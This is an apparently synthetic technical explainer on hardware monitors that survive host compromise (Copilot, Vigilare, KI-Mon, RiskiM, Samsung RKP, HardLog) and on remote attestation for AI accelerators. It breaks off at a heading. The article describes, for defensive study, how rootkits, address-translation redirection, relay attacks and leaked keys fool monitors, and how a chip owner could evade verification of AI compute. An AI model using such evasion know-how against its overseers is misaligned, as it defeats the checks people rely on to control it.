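# Hardware monitors that survive host compromise, and attestation on AI chips

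## What a monitor must withstand once the host is compromised

A hardware monitor is a component that checks a computer from outside the software running on it. Engineers have built them as plug-in cards, small computers on a server's mainboard, protected modes of the main processor and circuits inside a chip. They built all of these because an ordinary monitoring program runs under the operating system, so whoever controls the operating system also controls the program. Remote attestation is a related technique in which a device sends a signed report of its identity and software for someone elsewhere to check. Researchers and chip makers now apply both to AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. A company that rents such chips may want proof that the cloud operator cannot read its data, and a government may want proof that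 a chip's owner uses it as agreed.

The host is the main computer being monitored, including its operating system and any hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It manages memory, starts programs and handles their requests to the hardware. Host compromise means that an attacker controls the kernel or the hypervisor, and so everything that relies on it.

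### Why an agent inside the operating system fails

A monitoring agent gets its information, such as the list of running processes, from the kernel. Intruders exploit this with rootkits, programs that hide their presence from a machine's administrators. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004), a paper about a monitor on a plug-in card, describes how rootkits and detectors developed in response to each other. The simplest rootkits replace utilities such as `ps`, which lists processes, with doctored copies, and an administrator can catch them by running a clean copy from read-only media. Rootkits that modify the kernel defeat that test. Nearly all the kernel-modifying rootkits in the paper's survey overwrite entries in the system call table, the kernel's list of addresses for the functions that programs may request. A request to start a process then runs the attacker's code, which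 does the usual work but can also edit the kernel's records so that even a clean copy of `ps` omits the attacker's processes.

Some detectors inspected kernel memory, either through an interface that the kernel provides or by loading their own module into the kernel. A rootkit can tamper with the interface as it can with any other kernel function, and a rootkit already in the kernel can modify, replace or ignore the module. One tool, Samhain, could hide its own process so that an intruder with full privileges would not find and kill it.

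An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore stop the agent or, less noticeably, leave it running and feed it false data. Signing the agent's reports does not help, because the kernel can read the memory that holds the signing key, so the attacker can copy the key and sign false reports. Such agents work only against an attacker who has not prepared for them, but they still catch many rootkits, because many hide badly. Petroni and colleagues credit one checker with detecting dozens of the rootkits then in common use.

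### Five requirements

A monitor that is to survive host compromise has to meet five requirements:

1. It keeps running. A processor on its own card goes on executing its own program after an intruder has altered the host's kernel.
2. It sees the true state. The card fetches the contents of the host's memory itself instead of asking the kernel for a list of processes.
3. Its reports are authentic. The device signs each report with a key that no host software can read, so the host cannot alter one unnoticed.
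4. Its reports are fresh. Each report repeats a random number that the recipient has just chosen, so a recording of last week's clean report fails.
5. Its reports arrive. The recipient expects a report every minute and treats a missing one as a sign of attack.

Designs meet these requirements in different ways. Petroni and colleagues connected their card to the administrator's machine by a separate cable. Because the host cannot write to this cable, it largely authenticates the card's reports, as a signature would. They had considered a cheaper version that would pass encrypted messages through the host, but argued against it partly because an intruder could trivially disable the reporting, leaving the absence of reports as the only sign of trouble.

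Cryptography cannot fix that weakness. A signature shows that a message is genuine, but whoever controls the host, the network or the power supply can always stop the message from getting out. The draft *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, therefore lists forced transmission as out of scope. It says that if an attacker silences the reporting component, the recipient must rely on a timeout and assume compromise. Its companion draft, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), recommends a timeout of twice the reporting interval, so a machine that reports every five minutes would lose its trusted status after ten minutes of silence. Each message also carries a counter that only rises, so the host cannot fill the gap with old messages.

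Treating silence as an alarm has drawbacks. The alarm looks the same whether an intruder or a broken network switch caused it, and an attacker who only wants disruption can set it off at will. Waiting longer before raising the alarm reduces false alarms but gives an intruder more time to work. Someone must also be able to respond, and where nobody is, designers can make the device respond automatically. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference model, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh evidence of the system's health. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* examines CIDER, a similar recovery scheme for small networked devices. The device runs normally while authenticated tickets arrive from a central hub and resets into a recovery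 procedure when they stop, so an intruder who blocks the tickets triggers the reset.

### Five kinds of attacker

Whether a monitor meets the requirements depends on who is trying to defeat it.

| Attacker | Reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Controls the host's software but cannot touch the machine | Breaks in over the network and installs a kernel rootkit |
| Platform attacker | Also controls firmware (the low-level software stored on devices), peripheral devices or the server's management network | Rewrites the firmware of a network card |
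| Physical attacker | Can open the server and attach equipment to its boards, as its owner can | Places a probe between the processor and its memory |
| Laboratory attacker | Can open and probe the chip package itself | Edits circuits with a focused ion beam |
| Dishonest vendor | Signs false statements or ships hidden functions | Certifies a counterfeit device as genuine |

Published threat models for confidential computing, which uses hardware-isolated areas to protect data from the people who run the machine, differ most visibly on physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry statement, counts basic physical attacks as in scope, including monitoring memory buses and extracting data from chilled memory modules. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as electron-microscope probing. According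 to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether. Threat models also differ between products, and *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani et al., lists the cold-memory attack as covered for Intel's TDX but not for AMD's SEV. A claim that a system "resists physical attack" therefore means little unless the product and the attack are specified.

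Laboratory attacks are expensive and may be getting more so. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers an attacker who uses an ion beam to cut around a security circuit, and notes that most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve features as small as those on advanced AI chips.

A dishonest vendor needs no access to the machine, because everyone else's checks depend on trusting the vendor. ANSSI includes in this class anyone who obtains a copy of the keys stored in the hardware or is powerful enough to coerce a supplier. MITRE adds the operator of a verification service that approves evidence it should have rejected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verifier who distrusts the chip's designer has to establish both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor.

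Within each of these classes, it also matters whether the attacker owns the computer. When the attacker is an intruder, the owner chose the monitor, wants its reports and controls the building, so the owner will send a technician if a report goes missing. But the owner may be the party under inspection, with an outside verifier such as a regulator or a treaty partner relying on the monitor. Nobody on site then has an interest in catching deception, and the owner can open the server at leisure, filter its network traffic, blame missing reports on a power cut, and decide which machines the verifier hears about.

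*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) models this situation with two parties. The prover operates the machine, controls its workload, number formats, clocks and idle states, and may run undeclared computation. The verifier reads a power meter, and the analysis has to assume that the prover cannot forge the reading. Such an adversary may have large resources. The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a clandestine project with around $1 billion, and the harder case is a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly.

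Commercial attestation mostly assumes a weaker adversary. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of AI models, lets the adversary control the whole host, but it trusts the NVIDIA H100 GPU and excludes attacks that tap memory buses or swap GPUs. MITRE leaves physical attacks to the cloud provider's security controls, which is reasonable when the provider wants to keep its customers' trust but not when the provider is the suspect. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that physical possession makes further attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises and distrust one that somebody else owns. ANSSI advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to find another provider or use their own hardware, but a treaty inspector can do neither.

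### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a peripheral device read and write the host's main memory without the processor's help. The device supplies an address, and a memory controller carries out the transfer, arbitrating between the processor and the devices on the bus. Network cards, disk controllers and GPUs depend on DMA for speed. A monitor can use it to read memory without involving the kernel. On the PCs that Petroni and colleagues used, bus addresses corresponded one to one with physical memory addresses, so a card could read all of memory without the host translating addresses.

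The same openness lets a network card with malicious firmware copy secret keys or overwrite the kernel. Newer machines therefore place a memory-mapping unit, the IOMMU, between devices and memory. When a device issues an address, the IOMMU looks up the device's table, then either translates the address into a physical one or blocks the transfer. For example, a card whose table covers two buffers can reach only those buffers.

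The kernel or the hypervisor normally writes these tables. An intruder who controls the kernel can delete the monitor's entries, so the monitor can no longer read host memory. Worse, the intruder can point the entries at an untouched copy of the kernel elsewhere in memory while the altered kernel runs. The monitor would then hash the copy, find nothing wrong and send a report that is authentic, fresh and on time, but false. A monitor that depends on DMA needs some component beyond the intruder's control to set or check the tables.

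### Roots of trust, secure boot and protected execution

Every chain of checks has to start from a component that the verifier assumes is correct. This component, called the root of trust, is usually fixed in silicon. Birkholz and colleagues note that a root of trust can be recognised because the device produces no evidence about it, so an outside party, generally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

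From there the device takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software or settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. In a simple device, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, stores the result where the bootloader cannot alter it, and starts the bootloader, which does the same for the kernel. Measurements are often kept in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. To extend it, the hardware replaces the old value R with H(R ‖ m), where m is the new measurement, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Malicious code that loads late can extend the register, but without a restart it cannot bring back the value that a clean boot would have left there.

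Secure boot uses a similar chain to refuse bad code. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains that the root of trust checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, and each later component is then validated in turn. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* distinguishes this from measured boot, which records what ran and leaves a verifier to judge it. If an attacker reinstalls an old version with a known vulnerability, its signature is still valid, so secure boot accepts it unless the device also enforces a minimum version. With measured boot, the verifier can see the old version in the record.

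A signed measurement is only as trustworthy as the component that took it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found on many mainboards, stores and signs measurements that other components send it. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that a TPM by itself cannot guarantee that the data it receives is correct.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area isolated by hardware so that the host's software should be unable to read or change its code and data. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys it keeps from all software, decrypting data on the way in and encrypting it again on the way out. Bertani et al. list protection against direct memory access (DMA) in the threat models of all four TEE designs they compare.

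A TEE is attractive because it shrinks the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. The TCB no longer includes the host's operating system and hypervisor, but it still includes the processor, its firmware and the code inside the TEE. ANSSI warns that cloud providers often add their own firmware to the TCB, and that customers cannot always inspect this firmware.

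A TEE on the host's processor can keep a monitor's signing key from the kernel, but the host still controls when the TEE runs and can shut it down. This is why the Consortium, MITRE and ANSSI all exclude availability from the guarantee. The monitor also can't inspect the host, because it has access only to its own memory and whatever the host passes in. ANSSI writes that attackers have regularly circumvented TEE protections over the past ten years, and judges them insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

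### An attestation exchange, step by step

In attestation, a device proves its identity and measurements to a remote verifier with a signed report. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

1. The verifier generates an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device assembles a report from the nonce, its measurements, its firmware version and settings such as whether debugging is on. It signs the whole with its private key.
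3. The verifier checks the signature against the device's certificate, then follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it obtained beforehand.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware and software should produce, and rejects outdated versions and debugging modes.
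6. The verifier asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for instance because a key leaked.
7. If everything passes, the party relying on the result acts on it, perhaps by admitting the device to a network or releasing a decryption key.

NVIDIA runs online services for verification, reference values and revocation for its own GPUs.

Without the signature check, anyone could forge a report, and without the nonce, a compromised host could replay a report from before the break-in. A compromised host can still pass all these checks by forwarding the nonce to a healthy machine elsewhere and returning that machine's genuine report as its own. Spina and colleagues counter this relay attack by including in the signed report a commitment to the public key of the device's encrypted connection, so the verifier knows it is talking to the machine that produced the report.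 This works for a customer who wants to send data only to that machine. It is less effective against an owner, who can keep one healthy machine to respond to the verifier and run something else on the rest.

A passing report proves that a device with a certified key held the reported measurements and signed them after the verifier chose the nonce. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the verifier cannot tell from the nonce how long before signing the device collected its measurements, and that the device's state may change immediately afterwards. With boot-time measurements, the gap can be months. Spina and colleagues regard this as the central fault of current practice, since a workload can pass at boot and pick up a rootkit later. Repeating the exchange narrows the gap only if something inside the device measures the running software again, because signing the same boot-time hashes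 again adds no information about what has happened since boot.

A matching hash also identifies the code without showing that it is any good. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, notes that people still find critical vulnerabilities in software many years after its deployment. The paper proposes a public ledger of all the code that protected services run, so that auditors can trace a bad release to whoever signed it, which deters misconduct more than it prevents it.

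A TEE's attestation report also omits the machine's location. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that the report does not identify the machine's operator, so a user cannot tell whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or somewhere a stranger could open it. The workload may be missing from a report too. A report on a GPU's firmware and settings does not show which model the chip is training, and approved firmware will run a forbidden job just as it runs a permitted one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats proving that a declared computation ran as a separate problem, with its own protocols.

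All of this depends on the hardware signing only true statements. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for verifying reports from different kinds of TEE, explicitly assumes that nobody can manipulate the TEE into signing false measurements. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note that a corrupt processor could issue reports with any contents, including the identity of code it is not running. They suggest accepting only listed processors in known data centres and rejecting defective firmware. ANSSI reports that keys have already leaked through hardware attacks and weak cryptography. An owner who extracts such a key can attest to approved firmware on a machine that runs something else, and every step of the exchange will succeed until the manufacturer learns of the leak and revokes the certificate.

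## Checking the kernel from outside: Copilot and Samsung's kernel protection

Copilot and Samsung's Real-time Kernel Protection both check a kernel without trusting it. Copilot, the plug-in card from 2004, uses a separate processor to read the host's memory and reports suspicious changes after they happen. Samsung's system runs in a protected mode of a phone's own processor and can stop some changes before they take effect. Both are designed against attackers who work only through software.

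### How Copilot works

The Copilot prototype was a small computer on a card that plugged into a PCI slot, then the standard expansion slot in PCs. The host was a desktop PC running Linux, and a serial cable connected the card to an administrator's laptop. In standalone mode, the card could reject every attempt by the host to read or change its configuration, so an intruder could not reprogram it from the host.

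An intruder could still try to reset the PCI bus, which would stop the card from reading memory. On most PCs that meant rebooting the machine or resetting every card in it, possibly including the network card the intruder was connected through. An alarm would also be raised when the card stopped reporting.

The card works as follows:

1. The administrator gives it a list of addresses from a file that accompanies the kernel. They mark the kernel's code, the system call table and the list of loaded modules, which are pieces of code, such as drivers, that the kernel can add while it runs.
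2. The card translates these addresses. The kernel uses virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones with lookup tables called page tables, but direct memory access needs the physical address. For the kernel's main code on 32-bit Linux, the card just subtracts a constant, 0xc0000000, so virtual address 0xc0100000 becomes physical address 0x00100000. Modules have no such regular mapping. To find them, the card fetches the kernel's page tables from memory and follows them as the processor would, one 4-kilobyte page at a time.
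3. While the administrator believes the kernel is clean, the card hashes each region and stores the results as known-good values.
4. Every 30 seconds it reads and hashes the regions again.
5. If a hash differs, the card reports it to the laptop, where a person decides whether it reflects an attack or, say, a driver that somebody has just installed.

Ideally the card would detect any foreign code in memory. PC processors of the time did not mark which memory held executable code, so the card could not tell an attacker's program from harmless data. Petroni and colleagues reasoned that injected code does no damage until something makes the kernel run it, so they had the card watch the places where an attacker could redirect the kernel: its existing code and its jump tables, which hold the addresses of functions to call. Linux has many jump tables, but the prototype hashed only the system call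 table, the most common target. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that this left many openings for a clever rootkit.

The card detected all 12 rootkits tested, each within 30 seconds of its installation. Because it looks for any change rather than for signs of particular rootkits, it could in principle catch new ones too. But the test was fairly easy, because all 12 were publicly known rootkits whose writers had no reason to plan for such a card. Six were complete enough to be useful to a real intruder, and the rest each demonstrated only a single technique, such as hiding a process or recording keystrokes.

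Another weakness is that the prototype took its known-good values from the running host. If a rootkit was already present, its changes became part of the baseline and the card would never report them. Hashing the kernel's installation files instead is not simple, because the kernel changes parts of its own image while starting up.

### What periodic scans miss

A rootkit can alter the kernel and repair it between two scans. Suppose the card checks a table every T seconds, and a rootkit alters the table at a random moment and restores it d seconds later. If d is shorter than T, the chance that a scan catches the change is

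p = d / T

With scans every 30 seconds, a three-second change has a 10% chance of detection. If the rootkit makes n such changes at unrelated moments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten changes.

Scanning more often raises the chance of detection, but each scan competes with the host for memory and the bus. Petroni and colleagues measured this effect on a web server handling 90 simulated clients. The table lists their figures alongside the chance of detection given by the formula.

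| Time between scans | Chance of catching one 3-second change | Loss of web server throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10% | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 20% | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 3.80% |

Scanning without a pause cost about 13.5%.

The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the scans. An attacker who can predict them can restore the table just before each one and never be caught. Petroni and colleagues suggested randomising the intervals, and added that a rootkit which keeps undoing its work is less useful to its owner. A test rootkit in Moon's *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (2017) weakens the second point. It altered the system call table only while one chosen program was running and restored it before the processor switched to another, so the rootkit was always active for that program even though each change was brief.

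Hashing also fails for data that ought to change. The kernel's code should stay the same after startup, but its table of running processes changes constantly, so a stored hash would be out of date almost at once. The card also cannot take the kernel's locks, which stop one part of the kernel from reading data while another part is updating it, so it may read a half-finished update. The card can reread the list of modules, which rarely changes. Petroni and colleagues doubted that rereading would work for the process table, which some rootkits alter.

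Even a consistent copy of memory is only a string of bytes. To find the kernel's modules in it, a monitor has to know how the kernel arranges its data and follow the addresses stored there. Researchers call this difference between raw memory and its meaning the semantic gap, and an attacker can exploit it by changing the structures the monitor relies on. For example, Linux keeps its modules in a linked list, in which each entry holds the address of the next. Many rootkits load as a module and then remove their entry from the list. Their code stays in memory and can still run, but a monitor that follows the list won't find it.

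A compromised kernel can also defeat the monitor through address translation. Copilot and several later monitors worked out where the kernel's code lay in physical memory and assumed that the processor would keep running the code stored there. But the processor finds its code through the page tables, and it finds the page tables through an address in one of its registers. The kernel can change both, so an intruder who controls it can make the processor run altered code from elsewhere in memory. Researchers published this attack on external monitors, called address translation redirection, in 2014. The monitor keeps checking the original code, which is intact, and reports no tampering, just as it would if the intruder had redirected its reads through the IOMMU. A card on the PCI bus cannot read the processor's registers, so it cannot check which page tables are in use.

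Copilot cannot pause the processor. It can report that someone has changed the kernel but cannot guarantee that malicious code has not already run.

### Watching the memory bus

Vigilare, first published in 2012, replaced periodic scans with continuous observation. It connects to the memory bus, which the processor and other devices use to reach main memory, and copies the signals as they pass. A hardware filter discards all reads and compares the address of each write with the regions that should never change after startup, such as the kernel's code and the system call table. Vigilare treats any write to those regions as an attack. The monitor has its own processor and memory, and the host cannot interrupt it.

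Moon tested Vigilare with a simulated rootkit that altered the system call table and restored it 10 milliseconds to one second later. Vigilare detected every change. For comparison, Moon built a Copilot-style scanner on the same hardware. When it scanned once a second, it caught about half of the changes that lasted 500 milliseconds and no more than 5% of those shorter than 50 milliseconds, much as the formula predicts. When it scanned every 50 milliseconds, it caught every change that lasted longer than 50 milliseconds, but reduced the host's memory bandwidth by 17.5% on average. Vigilare caused no discernible slowdown, because it copies traffic that is already on the bus and makes no memory requests of its own.

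One version of Vigilare could also prevent changes. It sat between the bus and the memory and held each write for one clock cycle while it checked the address. Malicious writes never reached main memory, so a clean copy of the kernel remained there and the host could recover without rebooting. The delay had no visible effect on performance, because the monitor could check one write while the memory was handling the previous one.

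Vigilare's rule works only where every write is suspicious. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) ext
ends the approach to data that changes legitimately, using a filter that checks the value being written as well as the address. For instance, the kernel's table of file operations should only point to functions of known file systems, so the filter ignores writes that point to those functions and reports any others.

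Some changes are harmless or malicious depending on what else happens, so when the filter reports one, KI-Mon runs a longer check. For example, when a new module appears, KI-Mon hashes its code, waits 30 milliseconds and looks for the module in the kernel's list. If the entry is gone, KI-Mon checks whether the kernel has also released the module's memory, as it does when it removes a module properly. If the same code is still in memory, the module is still loaded but hidden from the list.

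In a test, KI-Mon detected all 100 brief changes of this kind. A scanner reading memory a thousand times a second detected 4%, and one running at its maximum rate, more than ten thousand times a second, detected 70%. By the formula above, the 4% suggests that each change lasted around 0.04 milliseconds. Scanning more than a thousand times a second also took more than 20% of the host's memory bandwidth.

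KI-Mon narrows the semantic gap for structures that someone has written rules for. The prototype could monitor eight address ranges at a time, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still exploit the gap.

Both designs also depend on writes appearing on the bus. Processors keep recently used data in caches, and many caches write changes to main memory only later. Lee and colleagues assumed a cache that passes on every write immediately, and thought it practically impossible for a rootkit to leave no trace in memory or on the bus. Moon later reported that this assumption could fail. On a host whose cache delays writes, a module could hide itself before the change left the cache, and the monitor would not detect it. Vigilare's protected regions are less exposed to this problem because the cache eventually writes an altered line to memory, and any write to those regions raises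 the alarm.

To close these gaps, a monitor needs information from inside the processor. Moon's next design, Kargos, took some of it from the trace port, a debugging output on most modern processors. Kargos checked that the processor, while running with kernel privileges, jumped only to genuine kernel code. To counter the redirection attack, it also checked that the kernel's addresses still led to the right physical memory. The overhead was about 1%, but the kernel needed small modifications.

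*RiskiM* (Hwang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added a dedicated interface to the processor. For every write to memory, the interface gives the monitor the address, the value and the location of the instruction that made the write. It also reports every jump from one piece of code to another and changes to control registers, including the one that locates the page tables.

The instruction's location lets RiskiM detect an attack that a bus monitor would miss. Kernel page tables change constantly, and a faulty driver might write an entry that looks normal. *A Hardware Platform for Ensuring OS Kernel Integrity on RISC-V* (2021), the fuller account of the system, reports a test of this case in which RiskiM raised the alarm because the write came from outside the code that is supposed to manage page tables.

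RiskiM also stores the return address of each function call in a separate list. When the function ends, RiskiM compares the stored address with the one the kernel uses, which exposes attacks that take over the kernel by changing return addresses. The slowdown ranged from zero to 1.77% on ten basic kernel operations, while a software-only version slowed one operation by 30%.

These gains require a modified processor, which the RiskiM team could build because RISC-V is an open processor design. The owner of an existing server can plug in a card like Copilot but cannot add RiskiM's interface to a finished chip.

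### Running the monitor on the host's own processor

A monitor that runs on the host's processor can read the processor's registers without new hardware, provided that it runs in a protected mode the kernel cannot access. HyperSentry (2010) and HyperCheck used System Management Mode, which Intel built into its PC processors for low-level firmware. When the processor enters this mode, everything else on the machine stops, so each check interrupts the host's work. Both systems also checked only from time to time. HyperSentry kept attackers from predicting its checks, but it could still miss a sufficiently brief change. NIGHTHAWK instead placed its monitor in Intel's Management Engine, a small processor in the chipset that runs alongside the main one.

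Samsung's engineers built Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP) to stop attacks before they took effect. *Hypervision Across Worlds* (Azab, Ning and colleagues, 2014) describes the system, which Samsung had by then installed on millions of phones, including the Galaxy Note 3 and S5.

RKP relies on TrustZone, a feature of the ARM-designed processors in most phones. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a smaller set of programs that Samsung has signed. The secure world can read and write all of the phone's memory, including a reserved part that the normal world cannot access. The kernel enters the secure world with a special call instruction.

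TrustZone alone does not let the secure world supervise the kernel, because the kernel can change its own page tables without notifying the secure world. These tables determine where each piece of memory appears and whether programs may write to it or run code from it. Samsung therefore modified the kernel so that it could no longer change the tables by itself.

The engineers first removed the kernel's instructions for changing critical settings, such as the location of the page tables or whether memory protection is on. In their place, the kernel calls RKP, which checks the request and makes the change. An attacker might try to supply the missing instructions, so RKP enforces three conditions:

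- Only the memory that holds the approved kernel code can run privileged instructions.
- The kernel cannot write to that memory.
- That memory contains none of the removed instructions.

The third condition is practical to check because ARM instructions have fixed lengths and positions. On PC processors an instruction can start at any byte, so an attacker could hide a forbidden instruction inside a harmless sequence.

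RKP also makes the page tables read-only for the kernel. To change an entry, for example to give memory to a new app, the kernel sends the new value to RKP. RKP keeps a record of every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory and rejects any change that would make kernel code or page tables writable. It applies the same test to every virtual address that maps to a page, because an attacker could otherwise modify a protected page through a second address.

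Suppose an attacker can write to the kernel's memory and wants to run new code with kernel privileges. The attacker can put the code in an ordinary data page, but the processor will not run it from there. Making the page executable requires changing a page table, which the kernel cannot write. RKP rejects a request to make that change, and the kernel has no instruction left for switching to a different set of page tables. Copilot could at best have detected the result afterward, with a delay of up to 30 seconds.

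The protection depends on the phone booting a modified kernel, since an unmodified one would still contain the instructions that Samsung's changes remove. Samsung ensures this by using secure boot and signing only kernels with those changes.

### What Samsung's protection costs and where it stops

Azab and colleagues measured an early development version of RKP and found that it reduced performance on standard phone benchmarks by 0.19% to 7.65%. Entering and leaving the secure world took around 2,000 processor cycles, so the delay was largest for tasks that change many page tables. Opening the photo gallery for the first time took 1.36 seconds instead of 1.08, and opening the camera took 2.59 seconds instead of 2.07. Starting the phone took about 2.5 seconds longer. The team found no measurable increase in power consumption.

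The kernel sends related page-table changes to RKP in groups to reduce the delays. According to the paper, a manufacturer might also suspend the protection during certain operations to save time. Anyone relying on RKP would therefore need to know both that a particular phone has it and how it is configured.

In security tests, RKP stopped two real attacks, Motochopper and vroot. The team then wrote its own attacks using two other known flaws. These attacks failed to overwrite the kernel's code and page tables but did overwrite other kernel data.

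RKP generally cannot stop attacks that trick the kernel into changing its own data, because the kernel has to be able to write that data. One such attack, towelroot, alters the record of a program's privileges, which gives an ordinary program full control without adding any code. An attacker may also be able to corrupt return addresses and string together fragments of approved code to do something its programmers never intended. RKP still prevents these attackers from changing page tables or loading new kernel code, but they can do a great deal of harm without doing either. RiskiM keeps a record of return addresses to counter attacks that corrupt them.

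RKP runs on the same processor as the kernel it protects, which creates a further risk. It has to accept requests from a kernel that an attacker may control, and other programs in the secure world accept requests too. The design assumes that the secure world's software handles every possible request correctly. By the time the paper appeared, another researcher had published a case where this assumption failed. A TrustZone interface mishandled a number too large for the space allotted to it, and an attacker could exploit the error. Researchers have since published further flaws in phones' TrustZone software.

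Azab and colleagues acknowledge that all of RKP's guarantees depend on the security of TrustZone. They argue that TrustZone's small interface makes flaws in it much rarer than flaws in the kernel. That is plausible, but a flaw in TrustZone has worse consequences. RKP runs at the phone's most privileged level, so an attacker who takes over that level can switch off the monitor and access everything it protected. Copilot is less exposed because its card takes no requests from the host in standalone mode, although it still has to interpret memory that an attacker may have altered.

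*SKEE* (2016), a later paper by some of the same engineers, describes TrustZone's secure world as monolithic. It criticises designs that protect the kernel by adding code to a more privileged layer, because each addition enlarges the trusted computing base. It instead proposes a protected environment for security tools at the kernel's own privilege level, so that a flaw in one of them would not give an attacker control of the more privileged layers.

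Some of the attackers RKP faces own the phone. Azab and colleagues describe Motochopper and vroot as malware, but people also use such tools to gain full control of their own phones. An owner who uses only software cannot install an unprotected kernel, because the phone starts only kernels that Samsung has signed. This gives RKP an advantage over Copilot, whose administrator can unplug the card. Samsung also wrote the monitor and decides when it applies, so an outside party relying on RKP would have to trust Samsung instead of the phone's owner.

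## Keeping the audit log out of the intruder's reach: HardLog

Copilot and RKP are meant to catch or stop changes to the kernel. A protected audit log is meant only to preserve the host's record of what happened before and during a break-in, so that investigators can reconstruct how the intruder got in even if they cannot trust anything the host has reported since.

An audit log is the operating system's record of security-related events, such as failed logins, program starts and new kernel modules. An intruder with full privileges can edit or delete it, and some malware deletes logs automatically. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that analysts saw signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated.

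### Entries from before and after the takeover

A remote intruder usually starts with control of an ordinary program, such as a web server, and then exploits a flaw in the kernel to gain full privileges. The kernel works properly and logs the intruder's preparations until the exploit succeeds, after which the intruder controls what it writes. Schneier and Kelsey concluded in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no security measure can protect entries written after that point, and HardLog ignores those entries.

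The earlier entries must therefore leave the host before the takeover. The simplest way is to send each entry to safe storage and delay the event until the storage confirms receipt, but this is slow. On the HardLog team's test machine, sending one 512-byte block over USB 3.0 took about 90 microseconds, which allows around 11,000 entries a second. A modern machine can produce hundreds of thousands a second. Sending blocks in batches of 2,000 was about 40 times faster, so existing systems collect entries in memory and send them at intervals, often of tens of seconds. An intruder needs only a few hundred milliseconds to reach the entries still in memory.

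### How HardLog works

HardLog sends the log to a separate audit device. The prototype was a $60 single-board computer with a $60 solid-state drive, connected to a Linux PC by USB. The device appends each entry to the log and gives the host no way to overwrite or delete earlier ones. Only the administrator can delete entries, through an encrypted connection that ends inside the device. The host relays this connection but cannot forge commands on it. The prototype also had its own power supply, so an intruder could not switch it off from the host.

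To limit the delays, HardLog divides events into two classes. It treats 11 system calls as critical, including those that start programs or change permissions, because most real attacks use one of them to run malicious code. Another 33, such as opening a file or sending data over the network, are non-critical. A critical event goes through these steps:

1. A program asks the kernel to start another program.
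2. The kernel writes a log entry to a buffer in the host's memory.
3. The kernel pauses the request and sends the device everything in the buffer, including earlier non-critical entries.
4. The device confirms that it has received the entries.
5. The kernel starts the new program.

If the new program takes over the kernel, the device already holds the log of the events that led up to the takeover.

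Non-critical events go ahead without waiting, and their entries follow within a fixed time. The longest delay is

d = 2t + c

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and get a confirmation, and c is a small constant for interrupting other work. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after a transmission has started. It has to wait for that transmission to finish and then for its own. A one-megabyte buffer took about 6 milliseconds to send, so the limit was 12 milliseconds plus c.

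An intruder who does not yet have full privileges might try to lengthen this delay by overloading the machine. HardLog therefore runs the sending code at the highest priority, shields it from most interrupts and reserves part of the processor's cache for it. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads that each made the fastest system call 10,000 times in a row, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each buffer size. The longest delay was under 15 milliseconds with a one-megabyte buffer and 83 milliseconds with a ten-megabyte buffer.

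Across eight common applications, HardLog slowed the machine by 6.3% on average. Linux's standard audit system, which leaves its log unprotected on the host's disk, slowed it by 9.5%. HardLog was faster mainly because it sends entries straight from the kernel instead of passing them through another program. The slowdown varied widely between applications, and the Redis database, which generates hundreds of thousands of entries a second, ran 48% slower with HardLog.

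Ahmad and colleagues argue that 15 milliseconds is short enough, because the exploits they tried needed long sequences of system calls that could easily take more than a few hundred milliseconds. If so, an intruder could erase only the last moments of the attack, and only if the takeover came at a non-critical event. Other researchers later reported that even a simple attack could tamper with logs in about 5 milliseconds on their machine. They also examined 164 published kernel exploits and found that a considerable number left no trace under widely used logging rules. A faster connection to the device would help against quick attacks, but the device still couldn't preserve events that the kernel never logged.

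### When the storage fills up

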